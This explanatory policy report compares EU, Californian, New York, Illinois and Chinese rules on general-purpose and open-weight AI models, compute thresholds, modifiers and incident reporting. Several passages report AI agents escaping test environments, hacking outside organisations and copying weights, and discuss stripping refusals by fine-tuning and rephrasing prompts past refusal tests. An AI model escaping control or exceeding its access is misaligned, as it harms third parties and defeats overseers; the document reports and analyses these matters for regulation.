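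The Act calls the developer the "provider". A provider can place a model on the market by offering it through an app or an API, or by uploading the weights to a public site, even free of charge. A Chinese company that uploads weights to an American site in the course of its commercial activity therefore comes under the Act if Europeans can download them. The site does not become a provider. If the developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product for the EU market becomes the provider instead.

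### Duties on every model and the open-source exemption

Every provider must write technical documentation, which the Commission's AI Office can request. It must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers outside the EU must appoint a representative there. None of these duties requires a provider to test for dangerous abilities or add safeguards.

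A developer that releases its model as open source does not need to write the documentation or appoint a representative. The Commission reasons that such models support research and are already transparent, because anyone can examine them. But published weights reveal little about the training data, so the developer must still have a copyright policy and publish the summary.

Many open-weight models do not qualify for the Act's open-source exemption. To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights along with information about the model's design and use, and let anyone use, change and share the model for free. A licence that allows only research, or that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users, is too narrow. Meta's Llama licences, for example, have required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. A developer may still forbid uses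 that pose a significant risk to public safety, as long as the restrictions are proportionate and do not single out particular groups.

The exemption removes only paperwork, because ordinary models have no safety duties under these rules. The lack of a representative could still make enforcement harder. If a developer in China publishes a mid-sized open-source model, the AI Office may have nobody in the EU to contact about it.

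### Extra duties from 10²⁵ operations

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold for export controls on weights. Systemic risk is the risk of large-scale harm, for instance to public health or security, from the capabilities of the most advanced models. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold or of learning that it will. Providers can know this before training starts, because they have to reserve the computing power in advance.

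The European Commission lists the additional duties in its FAQ on the Act. The provider must test the model with up-to-date methods, including simulated attacks, and assess and reduce the risks from its development, release and use. It must also report serious incidents and protect the weights and the machines that hold them against theft. A provider that releases the model as open source still has all these duties and also loses the exemption from documentation.

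Smaller models remain outside this part of the Act even when they are very popular. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with 27 billion weights, the size of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, would reach the threshold only after about 62 trillion tokens of training text:

10²⁵ ÷ (6 × 2.7 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 6.2 × 10¹³

The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced. It cannot rely on its safeguards to show this, because the Commission regards them as managing the risk rather than disproving it. This is especially sensible for open-weight models, since other people may remove the safeguards.

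The Commission does not tie its comparison with the most advanced models to a fixed level of ability, so a model could lose its systemic-risk status simply because better ones have appeared. This is a weakness because a model that could help someone make a pathogen in 2025 could still do so in 2027.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of a new one. In its July 2025 guidelines, the Commission says this happens only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of such a difference, it compares the training compute, C, of the modification with that of the original model:

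C(modification) > C(original) ÷ 3

Training a model with 500 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³, or 3 × 10²⁵, operations. Anyone who modifies that model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of that compute, or 10²⁵ operations. Fine-tuning all the weights on 3.3 billion tokens, the equivalent of tens of thousands of books, takes about 10²² operations, a thousandth of the threshold.

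If one AI chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, a thousand chips would finish the fine-tuning in seven hours but would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. Few modifiers have such resources, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently meet the threshold. It expects the number to grow as modifiers use more compute.

When a modifier trains all the weights, the number of weights cancels out of the comparison of training compute, so the modifier exceeds the threshold if it used more than a third as much text as the original developer. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because a fixed one would have treated the same fine-tuning data differently depending on the size of the model.

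Some modifiers do not know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it. For them, the Commission replaces the original figure with the general threshold for that class of model:

| Original model | Training compute | Line if the modifier knows this figure | Line if the modifier cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.4 × 10²³ | 3.3 × 10²² |
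| 500 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |

The replacement threshold is normally stricter than the actual one, so a modifier planning a large training run has a reason to find out the actual figure. Even the lowest threshold in the table is three times the fine-tune's 10²² operations.

If the original model did not pose systemic risk, a modifier that crosses the threshold has duties covering only its changes and the new training data. If the original did pose systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and take on all the extra duties for such models.

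A customer who orders fine-tuning through a developer's hosted service may not count as the modifier. The Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor, and the developer keeps the weights in such a service. People who fine-tune a model as a hobby and upload the result may also fall outside the rules, because placing a model on the market requires a commercial activity.

The one-third rule can also leave no one responsible for a large model's systemic risks. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the threshold of 10²⁵, and a second company could then add 2.5 × 10²⁴, below its own threshold of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ (one third of the original compute). The total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ would trigger the presumption of systemic risk if one company had done all the training. The Commission could examine such a case individually, since the one-third test is only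 indicative, but it would not learn of the case from the compute thresholds alone.

### Whether compute tracks danger

The Commission calls training compute "an imperfect proxy" for a model's generality and capabilities. The proxy works fairly well for models trained from scratch, because developers generally need more computation to build a more capable model with the same methods. Distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one, makes it less reliable. The small model's developer must count the operations used to generate private training text with the large model, but not the operations used to train the large model. The American rule of 2025 would have counted both in some cases.

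Compute is an even poorer guide to the danger of a modification. Later experiments on released weights show that fine-tuning on a small set of examples can remove a model's refusals. Training the model with 500 billion weights on 10 million tokens would take 3 × 10¹⁹ operations, about 1/330,000 of the threshold for becoming a provider, whether the text consists of poems or of answers to requests for weapons. But a company that trained it on 4 trillion tokens of harmless scientific text would become a provider.

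The Commission's broader test, a significant change in systemic risk, could in principle cover someone who removes a powerful model's refusals, and the guidelines also call for a case-by-case assessment. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this answer would have a good argument against treating a modification below that threshold as a new model.

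The main reason for a numerical threshold is that people can check it. Companies usually know or can estimate how much computing power they used, whereas measuring how much a modification changes a model's danger requires specialised tests and agreement on what the results mean. The AI Office could not test every derivative of a popular open-weight model. The Commission also wanted most businesses to be able to adapt models without taking on a developer's duties. Modifications above the threshold probably involve a lot of new data, which makes the copyright policy and the training summary more useful.

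The Commission also thinks the original developer cannot reasonably predict how a modification above the threshold will change the systemic risk, so the modifier has to assess it. This implies that the original developer should consider smaller modifications before release. For example, a developer that publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations should expect someone to remove its refusals.

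This divides responsibility better than the one-third rule alone suggests, because the original developer is easy to find and can still act before publication. But it works only for models that pose systemic risk. Below 10²⁵ operations, the original developer normally has no duty to assess the danger, and a person who removes the safeguards with a small fine-tune does not acquire one. California legislators also set a threshold for modified models, but they used a fixed number of operations, and the governor vetoed the bill.

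### The Code of Practice on security and open release

The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts completed in July 2025, describes in more detail how developers can meet their duties. Developers that do not sign must show the AI Office how they comply by other means, and the Commission warns that they may receive more requests for information. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed in 2025, while Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

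That chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories decide which attackers they need to protect the weights against, including outside criminals and their own staff. They keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, restrict access to the weights and encrypt them. These duties continue until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them. A model is exempt from the security commitment if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. The American export rule has a similar exemption.

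The Code allows open release, but before placing the model on the market, the developer must assess the risks and report on them to the AI Office, and it may proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable. Safeguards must be robust enough for the planned method of distribution, including against attempts to remove them through fine-tuning. The Code lists giving access in stages, without publishing the weights at first, as one measure. A developer could offer the model as a hosted service, see how people misuse it, and decide later whether to release the weights.

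This is the most important safety check for open weights in the EU's rules because it comes before release. Its main weakness is that developers write their own criteria for acceptable risk. The AI Office can challenge those criteria, but a developer eager to publish has an incentive to make them lenient. Even one acting in good faith could misjudge what others will achieve by fine-tuning the model.

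### Rules on systems and their outputs

The Act's rules on AI systems do not depend on training compute. The Act prohibits some uses, such as certain forms of social scoring, and sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses, including many in recruitment and law enforcement. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Transparency duties apply to chatbots and generated content. When the Commission proposed the Act, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

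The Act covers a company outside the EU if someone uses its system's output in the EU, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). For example, once the high-risk rules apply, they would cover a recruitment firm in Singapore that runs an open-weight model on its own server and sends rankings of applicants to a client in Madrid. Open-source systems are generally exempt unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. The Act does not impose duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal purposes.

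The transparency rules require companies that offer generative systems to mark text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. People who publish deepfakes in a professional capacity must disclose that AI made them. These duties have applied since August 2, 2026, and the Commission has published compliance guidelines, as the law firm Cobalt explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. Companies with systems already on the market had until December 2 to start marking those systems' output.

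Marking is much easier to enforce on a hosted service than on open weights. The first public version of Stable Diffusion added an invisible watermark in a separate step of the published code, and users could delete that step. Someone who ran the altered version for a business would be breaking the law, but without the mark, its images would be harder to trace to an AI system.

An amendment to the Act comes closer to combining rules on outputs with rules on safeguards. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned companies from placing on the market systems intended to generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The ban also covers general-purpose generative AI without reasonable safeguards, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss in *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The explanatory part of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* lists possible safeguards, including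 removing such images from the training data and filtering the output.

The safeguards must account for foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". It is unclear whether a small fine-tune counts as significant. If it does not, the developer of an open image system may need safeguards that survive fine-tuning, which filters outside the weights cannot provide. If it does, a developer could comply with safeguards that a moderately skilled user can undo. Under the regulation, the corrections a developer must make after misuse also depend on how it distributes its system, so an open-source developer may have lighter duties than a company that controls a website.

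The July 2026 amendments postponed the high-risk rules because standards and national authorities were not ready. The main dates are now:

| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Duties on new general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Commission's enforcement powers over these models | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking and disclosure of AI-generated content | August 2, 2026; December 2, 2026 for marking by existing systems |
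| New ban on systems for sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | December 2, 2026 |
| Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2027 |
| High-risk uses such as recruitment | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

The August 2027 deadline can also apply to a version released today if the original model was on the market before August 2025, because the Commission treats all versions that a developer builds from the same large pre-training run as one model.

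### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission can now demand information about general-purpose models, evaluate them and request that a provider reduce a model's risks or recall it. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall could take a hosted model away from its users, as the American order of June 2026 did with Claude Fable 5. Recalling an open-weight model would stop only the developer's own distribution.

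The AI Office has limited staff for this work. Before the new powers took effect, about 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Commission still started quickly, sending information requests to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia by late August (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*).

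OpenAI and Anthropic have received particular attention because of two incidents in the summer. An OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, while an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but it considered them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Commission asked, among other things, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. On October 9, it also convened a special meeting of its scientific advisers on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

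Formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on people familiar with the matter and cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. These would be the first such cases, and both concern closed models.

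### The argument that research falls outside the Act

Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) points out that the Act may not cover these incidents. The Act excludes models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research, but this probably would not protect a company that intends to sell the model. A broader exclusion covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that it exempts the companies' tests.

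The Act's text supports this argument. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The exclusion for testing does not cover tests "in real world conditions", but the Act defines these as temporary trials of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. An agent that unexpectedly breaks into another company's computers does not fit that description well.

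The Commission could reply that providers must manage systemic risk throughout a model's life, which it considers to begin with the large pre-training run. Providers must also assess risks that stem from development and report serious incidents, which the Commission says include cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights. The people Stanciuc cites say the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

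If the escaped version came from the same pre-training run as a model already on the market, the Commission could avoid the question of whether the Act covers unreleased models. It could treat both versions as one model and argue that the exclusion ended with the first release. Some internal uses also count as placing a model on the market, such as when a company needs the model to provide a service to customers. The outcome may therefore depend on which versions the companies were testing and what else they used them for.

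Euronews (2026) reported in July that technology companies dispute that the rules apply before a model's launch. It added that leading developers had preferred evaluations by Britain's AI Security Institute, which has no regulatory power. The European Commission says the Act requires developers to evaluate advanced models and assess their risks before placing them on the market. Both positions could be partly right. A company might owe no duties for a model it never releases, but if it does release one, it might have to show that it completed the assessment beforehand.

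## California's vetoed SB 1047 and the state laws that followed

The EU's AI Act places few duties on anyone for small changes to a model, but California's legislature tried to make the original developer responsible for much of what other people did with its model. Its *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have barred a developer from releasing a very large model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model, or certain versions made from it, would cause or materially enable a catastrophe. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since passed laws that mainly require developers to publish documents and report incidents.

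### Covered models and their derivatives

SB 1047 applied to a "covered model", which had to pass a threshold for computation and another for cost:

| | Training operations | Cost at market prices for cloud computing |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | More than 10²⁶ | More than $100 million |
| Fine-tuned version that counts as a new covered model | At least 3 × 10²⁵ | More than $10 million |

The cost condition would have exempted more models as computing became cheaper. If the price of computing halved, a model that once cost $120 million to train could be trained for $60 million and would fall outside the bill. A state agency was to update the operation thresholds from 2027, but the dollar amounts would have risen only with inflation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* examines an earlier version of the bill, which had no cost condition and also covered models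 that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The developer would also have had duties concerning "covered model derivatives". These included unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, and fine-tuned copies that stayed below the threshold for a new model.

Suppose a Californian company had published a model with 500 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, and at a dollar per 10¹⁸ operations it cost $120 million. A second company that wanted to adapt the model would become the developer of a new covered model once it had trained all the weights on another 10 trillion tokens:

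6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 3 × 10²⁵

That company would then have had to test its version and take responsibility for it. A hobbyist who fine-tuned the same weights on 10 million tokens would have had none of a developer's duties. That fine-tuning would use a millionth as many operations and cost about $30.

The final text of SB 1047 covered fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this leaves out a hobbyist's $30 version, the kind outsiders are most likely to make. The omission was probably a drafting error, because elsewhere the bill required developers to describe how their tests assessed the risks of later modifications, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards, regardless of cost. The state could also have argued that the original model had "materially enabled" any harm the cheap version caused.

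### Duties before release and the limit on shutdown

Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" under SB 1047. Before release, the developer would have had to assess whether the model could cause a "critical harm", keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to add appropriate safeguards. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical or biological weapon and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count.

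SB 1047's shutdown duty covered training and copies "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights would have had to shut down its own service, but not copies on other people's computers. The same limit applied to the duties to secure derivatives and report incidents involving them.

The limit did not apply to the decision to release. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes developers as liable for models "they directly control", which is too narrow. The ban on release and the duty to add safeguards covered derivatives without mentioning control, so a developer would have had to consider what others might do with the weights before publishing them. It also could not have used a licence to pass its liability to them, because the bill would have made such terms void.

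For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for later violations. The company in the example would have faced up to $12 million for a first violation, plus any damages.

### The objection from open-weight developers

According to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024), Google, OpenAI and Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it. Open-weight developers and their allies objected that they would be held responsible for changes other people made to their models. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, argued that no developer can predict every use of its model and that fear of liability would make companies stop publishing weights.

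Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced the bill, replied that developers would not have to shut down copies they no longer controlled, and the final text says so. Amendments also made companies responsible for models they fine-tuned on a large scale. Other changes replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care, and removed a proposed regulator and a penalty for perjury. California law already makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care, so a developer could arguably have faced a lawsuit over a reckless release even without SB 1047. The bill would have added specific duties before release and let the attorney general enforce them.

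The amendments addressed the objection about shutdown better than the objection about changes made by strangers. The developer of an open-weight model can't rely on filters, and in 2024 nobody knew how to make trained refusals reliably survive fine-tuning. If tests showed that such a model could help someone build a biological weapon, reasonable care might have meant keeping the weights private. So the critics were right that the bill could have prevented some open releases, but only for extremely large models and extreme harms. Four months after the veto, the US Commerce Department still knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

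### Newsom's case against regulating by size

Newsom (2024) wrote in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* that the central question was whether to regulate models by the cost and computation needed to develop them or by their actual risks. He thought a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, regardless of whether the system was used in high-risk environments, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

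The first criticism is that the bill covered too few models, and the obvious remedy would have been to extend it. The blogger thezvi, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, did not believe that Newsom really found the bill too narrow. The second is that the bill burdened harmless uses, which is a good argument for regulating an AI system that screens job applicants or controls a power plant. It is less persuasive for open weights, because a developer that publishes a model cannot know where people will run it. Someone planning an attack is also unlikely to follow deployment rules, whereas the developer can still act before publication.

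Although he vetoed the bill, Newsom agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to regulate AI, and said he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous 30 days. He also convened a group of experts, whose June 2025 report recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*.

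### SB 53 and the return of the size threshold

A year to the day after the veto, Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025). It took effect in January 2026 and applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. SB 1047 used the same number but added a cost condition, and both bills apply regardless of where a model is deployed. Newsom evidently found a size threshold acceptable when it triggered a duty to publish documents rather than a possible ban on release. A rough threshold does less damage if the worst consequence for a harmless model is unnecessary paperwork.

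Developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including that of affiliates, must publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and how they consider those risks when deciding whether to release a model. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. Smaller frontier developers only have to report serious incidents, avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and publish basic information such as a model's intended uses. A company that gives its weights away may find it easier to stay below the revenue limit than one that charges for access, unless it belongs to a large corporate group.

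SB 53 treats publishing weights as deployment, because its definition of "deploy" includes making a model available for modification or copying. The developer of an open-weight model therefore has the same duties at release as a company that opens a hosted service. The developer can publish its report at the same time as the weights, so officials and outside experts might first read about a danger when it is too late to withdraw the model. The one clear difference between the two cases is that a developer's framework must cover security only for "unreleased" weights.

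The law has no equivalent of SB 1047's provisions on model derivatives. A careful developer would still consider malicious fine-tuning in its framework, since catastrophic risk includes the risk that deployment will materially contribute to mass deaths. But the developer chooses its own methods and standards. If it breaks its framework, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold.

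Under SB 53, someone who modifies another company's model appears to become a frontier developer only if they use more than 10²⁶ operations themselves, because the definition refers to the computing power that "the person has used". The second company in the earlier example, with its 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would have been responsible for a new model under SB 1047 but would have no duties under SB 53. The original developer has to publish a new report if it releases a substantially modified version of its own model, but not if someone else releases one.

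### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and amendments in March 2026 brought it close to SB 53. The amendments define large developers by California's revenue threshold instead of by computation, and they cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The final law leaves out the audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

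The amending text, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses the same definitions of deployment and frontier models as California. It adds a requirement that large developers register and update their filing if ownership of a model changes. Publishing weights under a licence probably does not count as a change of ownership. The act also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm, so the developer of an open-weight model could blame a person who had removed its safeguards.

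Illinois followed with SB 315 on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) point out in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes significantly further by requiring annual independent audits. The audits and the duty to publish a framework both begin in 2028. California legislators had considered requiring audits from 2030, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53*, but dropped the requirement.

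The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and requires that the auditor be able to see unredacted documents. The auditor checks whether the company has substantially complied with its duties, not whether its models are safe. The audit could still reveal that a company skipped tests it had promised. If a developer releases a model's weights, though, an annual audit may come months later, when the developer can no longer correct the copies.

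| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53, California | RAISE Act, New York | SB 315, Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Does publishing weights change the duties? | Yes: safeguards and risk tests must allow for others' changes, but shutdown covers only controlled copies | Hardly: it counts as deployment, and required security practices cover only unreleased weights | As in California | As in California |
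| Is a modifier covered? | From 3 × 10²⁵ operations and $10 million | Apparently only above 10²⁶ operations of their own | As in California | Probably as in California |
| Must the developer report stolen weights? | Yes, if the theft increases the risk of critical harm | Only if death or injury results | As in California | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
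| Independent audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |

### Stolen weights and other incidents

The three laws are weakest on the theft of weights. If a foreign intelligence service secretly copied a closed model, the developer would have to report the theft as a critical safety incident only if it caused a death or injury. By then, the thieves could have used the model for months or passed it on. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours, early enough for the authorities to warn likely targets, if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. New York's regulator may add reporting requirements and could perhaps close this gap without a new law.

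Published weights can hardly be stolen, since anyone may download them. A developer would still have to report a catastrophe if it discovered that someone had used its frontier model to cause it. But the developer does not see what people do with their copies, and might learn from the news that its model was involved.

The definition of an incident also leaves out many failures inside a company. If an AI agent escapes from a test and hacks another organisation without injuring anyone or doing catastrophic damage, the developer must report it only if the agent deceived the company to get around its controls and thereby showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has nevertheless sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards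 and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The allegations concern OpenAI's conduct, so they do not depend on whether it published any weights.

### Attempts to override the state laws

Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding these three. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. For now, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as a national standard in practice, because developers of advanced models will operate in those states as well as in the rest of the country.

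Members of Congress have proposed replacing these state laws with federal rules. A bipartisan draft from June 2026 would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Large developers would instead have federal duties to address and disclose catastrophic risks. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that one safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft by Senate negotiators that would also override state AI laws, but would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models. The power to block models could be more useful for regulating open weights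 than any of the state laws if officials could use it before the weights are published.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that the midterm elections will not end the patchwork of state laws but could lead to a federal standard. SB 53 already allows for one. It gives way where Congress overrides it, and California can accept compliance with equivalent federal rules on incident reports. Illinois would accept federal rules as a substitute only if they also required independent audits. As worded, the House draft would seem to end the duties that states impose on developers but leave room for state laws on harmful outputs, such as sexual images of real people.

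## China's rules on public AI services and their treatment of open weights

China's main AI rules apply to companies that offer a service to the public, whatever the size of the model, while the American state laws apply to companies that train very large models, wherever people use them. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services with six other central regulators in July 2023, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The measures took effect that August.

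The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English translation in AGORA) cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China, including through an API. Companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public there are exempt. A Shanghai bank can therefore run Qwen3.8-27B on its own servers to summarise internal files without coming under the measures, but it becomes a provider subject to them if it puts a chatbot with the same weights on its website.

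The measures do not mention publishing weights. Weights on a download site generate no content, so uploading them does not seem to make a developer a provider.

### What a provider must do

A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the CAC. In practice this includes most public chatbots. Officials test the service themselves and can delay its launch, so the process, though called a filing, works much like a licence.

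A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654, describes the tests. It is formally a recommendation, but a company that wants to complete its filing has good reason to follow it. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and MiniMax, among others, helped draft it, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026). The refusal figures in the table come from a summary by Tech Jack Solutions.

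| What the provider tests | Material | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 random items of each type, such as text or images | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | A bank of at least 2,000 questions | 90% free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
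| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The standard lists 31 risks, including incitement to subvert state power, terrorism, discrimination, breaches of privacy and grossly inaccurate medical information. A developer cannot pass by making its model refuse everything political, because the model may refuse no more than 15 of the 300 questions it should answer, and some of those are about China's political system and history.

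If a service produces illegal content, the provider must stop generating it, remove it, retrain the model to prevent a recurrence and report it to the authorities. An April 2023 draft of the measures gave providers three months to retrain the model, but the final text sets no deadline. Providers must also act against users who use the service to break the law, by warning them, limiting what they can do or closing their accounts.

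### Labels on generated content

Since September 1, 2025, separate rules have required providers to label AI-generated content in two ways. Users must be able to see or hear one label, such as a notice on a synthetic video. The other is in the file's metadata and identifies the provider. Social media platforms must check for the metadata label and tell their users when they find it. If the label is missing but a platform detects other traces of AI, the platform must mark the content as suspected AI output.

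Like filters, these labels come from software around the model, so anyone who uses downloaded weights for a public service in China has to add them again. The rules also forbid people to remove labels maliciously or supply tools for doing so, but this ban does not cover someone who generates a picture at home that never had a label. The duty on platforms is useful in such cases because it does not depend on finding the person who ran the model.

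The standard similarly requires providers of models that run on a phone or other device to include a security module that checks outputs against a keyword list and keeps logs. Providers must also send updates when the device is online. These requirements extend some of a hosted service's controls to a local copy, but only while people use the provider's app.

### How output tests change the weights

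A provider cannot use an output filter to pass the 90% test, because the standard tests "original content that is directly output by the model" (CSET's translation), before any other processing. The developer therefore has to change the weights, and the standard suggests fine-tuning on examples labelled for safety. When monitoring reveals a problem in a running service, the provider must fine-tune the model again. The provider must also carry out a new internal assessment after an important update.

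One weakness is that the standard also suggests using a bank of risky test questions to improve the model. If the same questions appear in the assessment, a model can learn to handle them without becoming safer on others. Providers must update their assessment questions every month, which should reduce this problem. CSET also doubts that the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the standard while Chinese developers compete fiercely and replace their models quickly.

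An earlier version of the requirements, AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* from February 2024, affected the choice of weights more directly by requiring providers that built on another company's foundation model to use one already filed with the authorities. This ruled out unfiled foreign models such as Llama. The main text of the 2025 standard omits the requirement.

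Developers often publish the model they have trained for their Chinese service, so China's output rules also affect users abroad. Graham Webster, who studies Chinese technology policy, notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that some political constraints are already built into the weights at release. But the measures do not require developers to publish the version they tested, and several developers also publish base models that have not been fine-tuned to follow the rules. Others can also reverse the fine-tuning. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects censored in China.

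The pass marks are also better suited to a monitored service than to a published file. A model that answers 5% of forbidden questions passes the refusal test. If each new wording of a question had an independent 5% chance of success, someone who tried 14 wordings would have about an even chance of getting an answer:

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 0.51

The provider of a hosted service must watch for repeated attempts to generate prohibited content and suspend the user, but no one tracks such attempts when a person runs the weights on their own computer.

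### The export limits proposed in October 2026

Chinese law can restrict weights more directly through technology export controls. On October 16, 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) set a November 15 deadline for public comments. The ministries do not appear to have issued the final catalogue yet.

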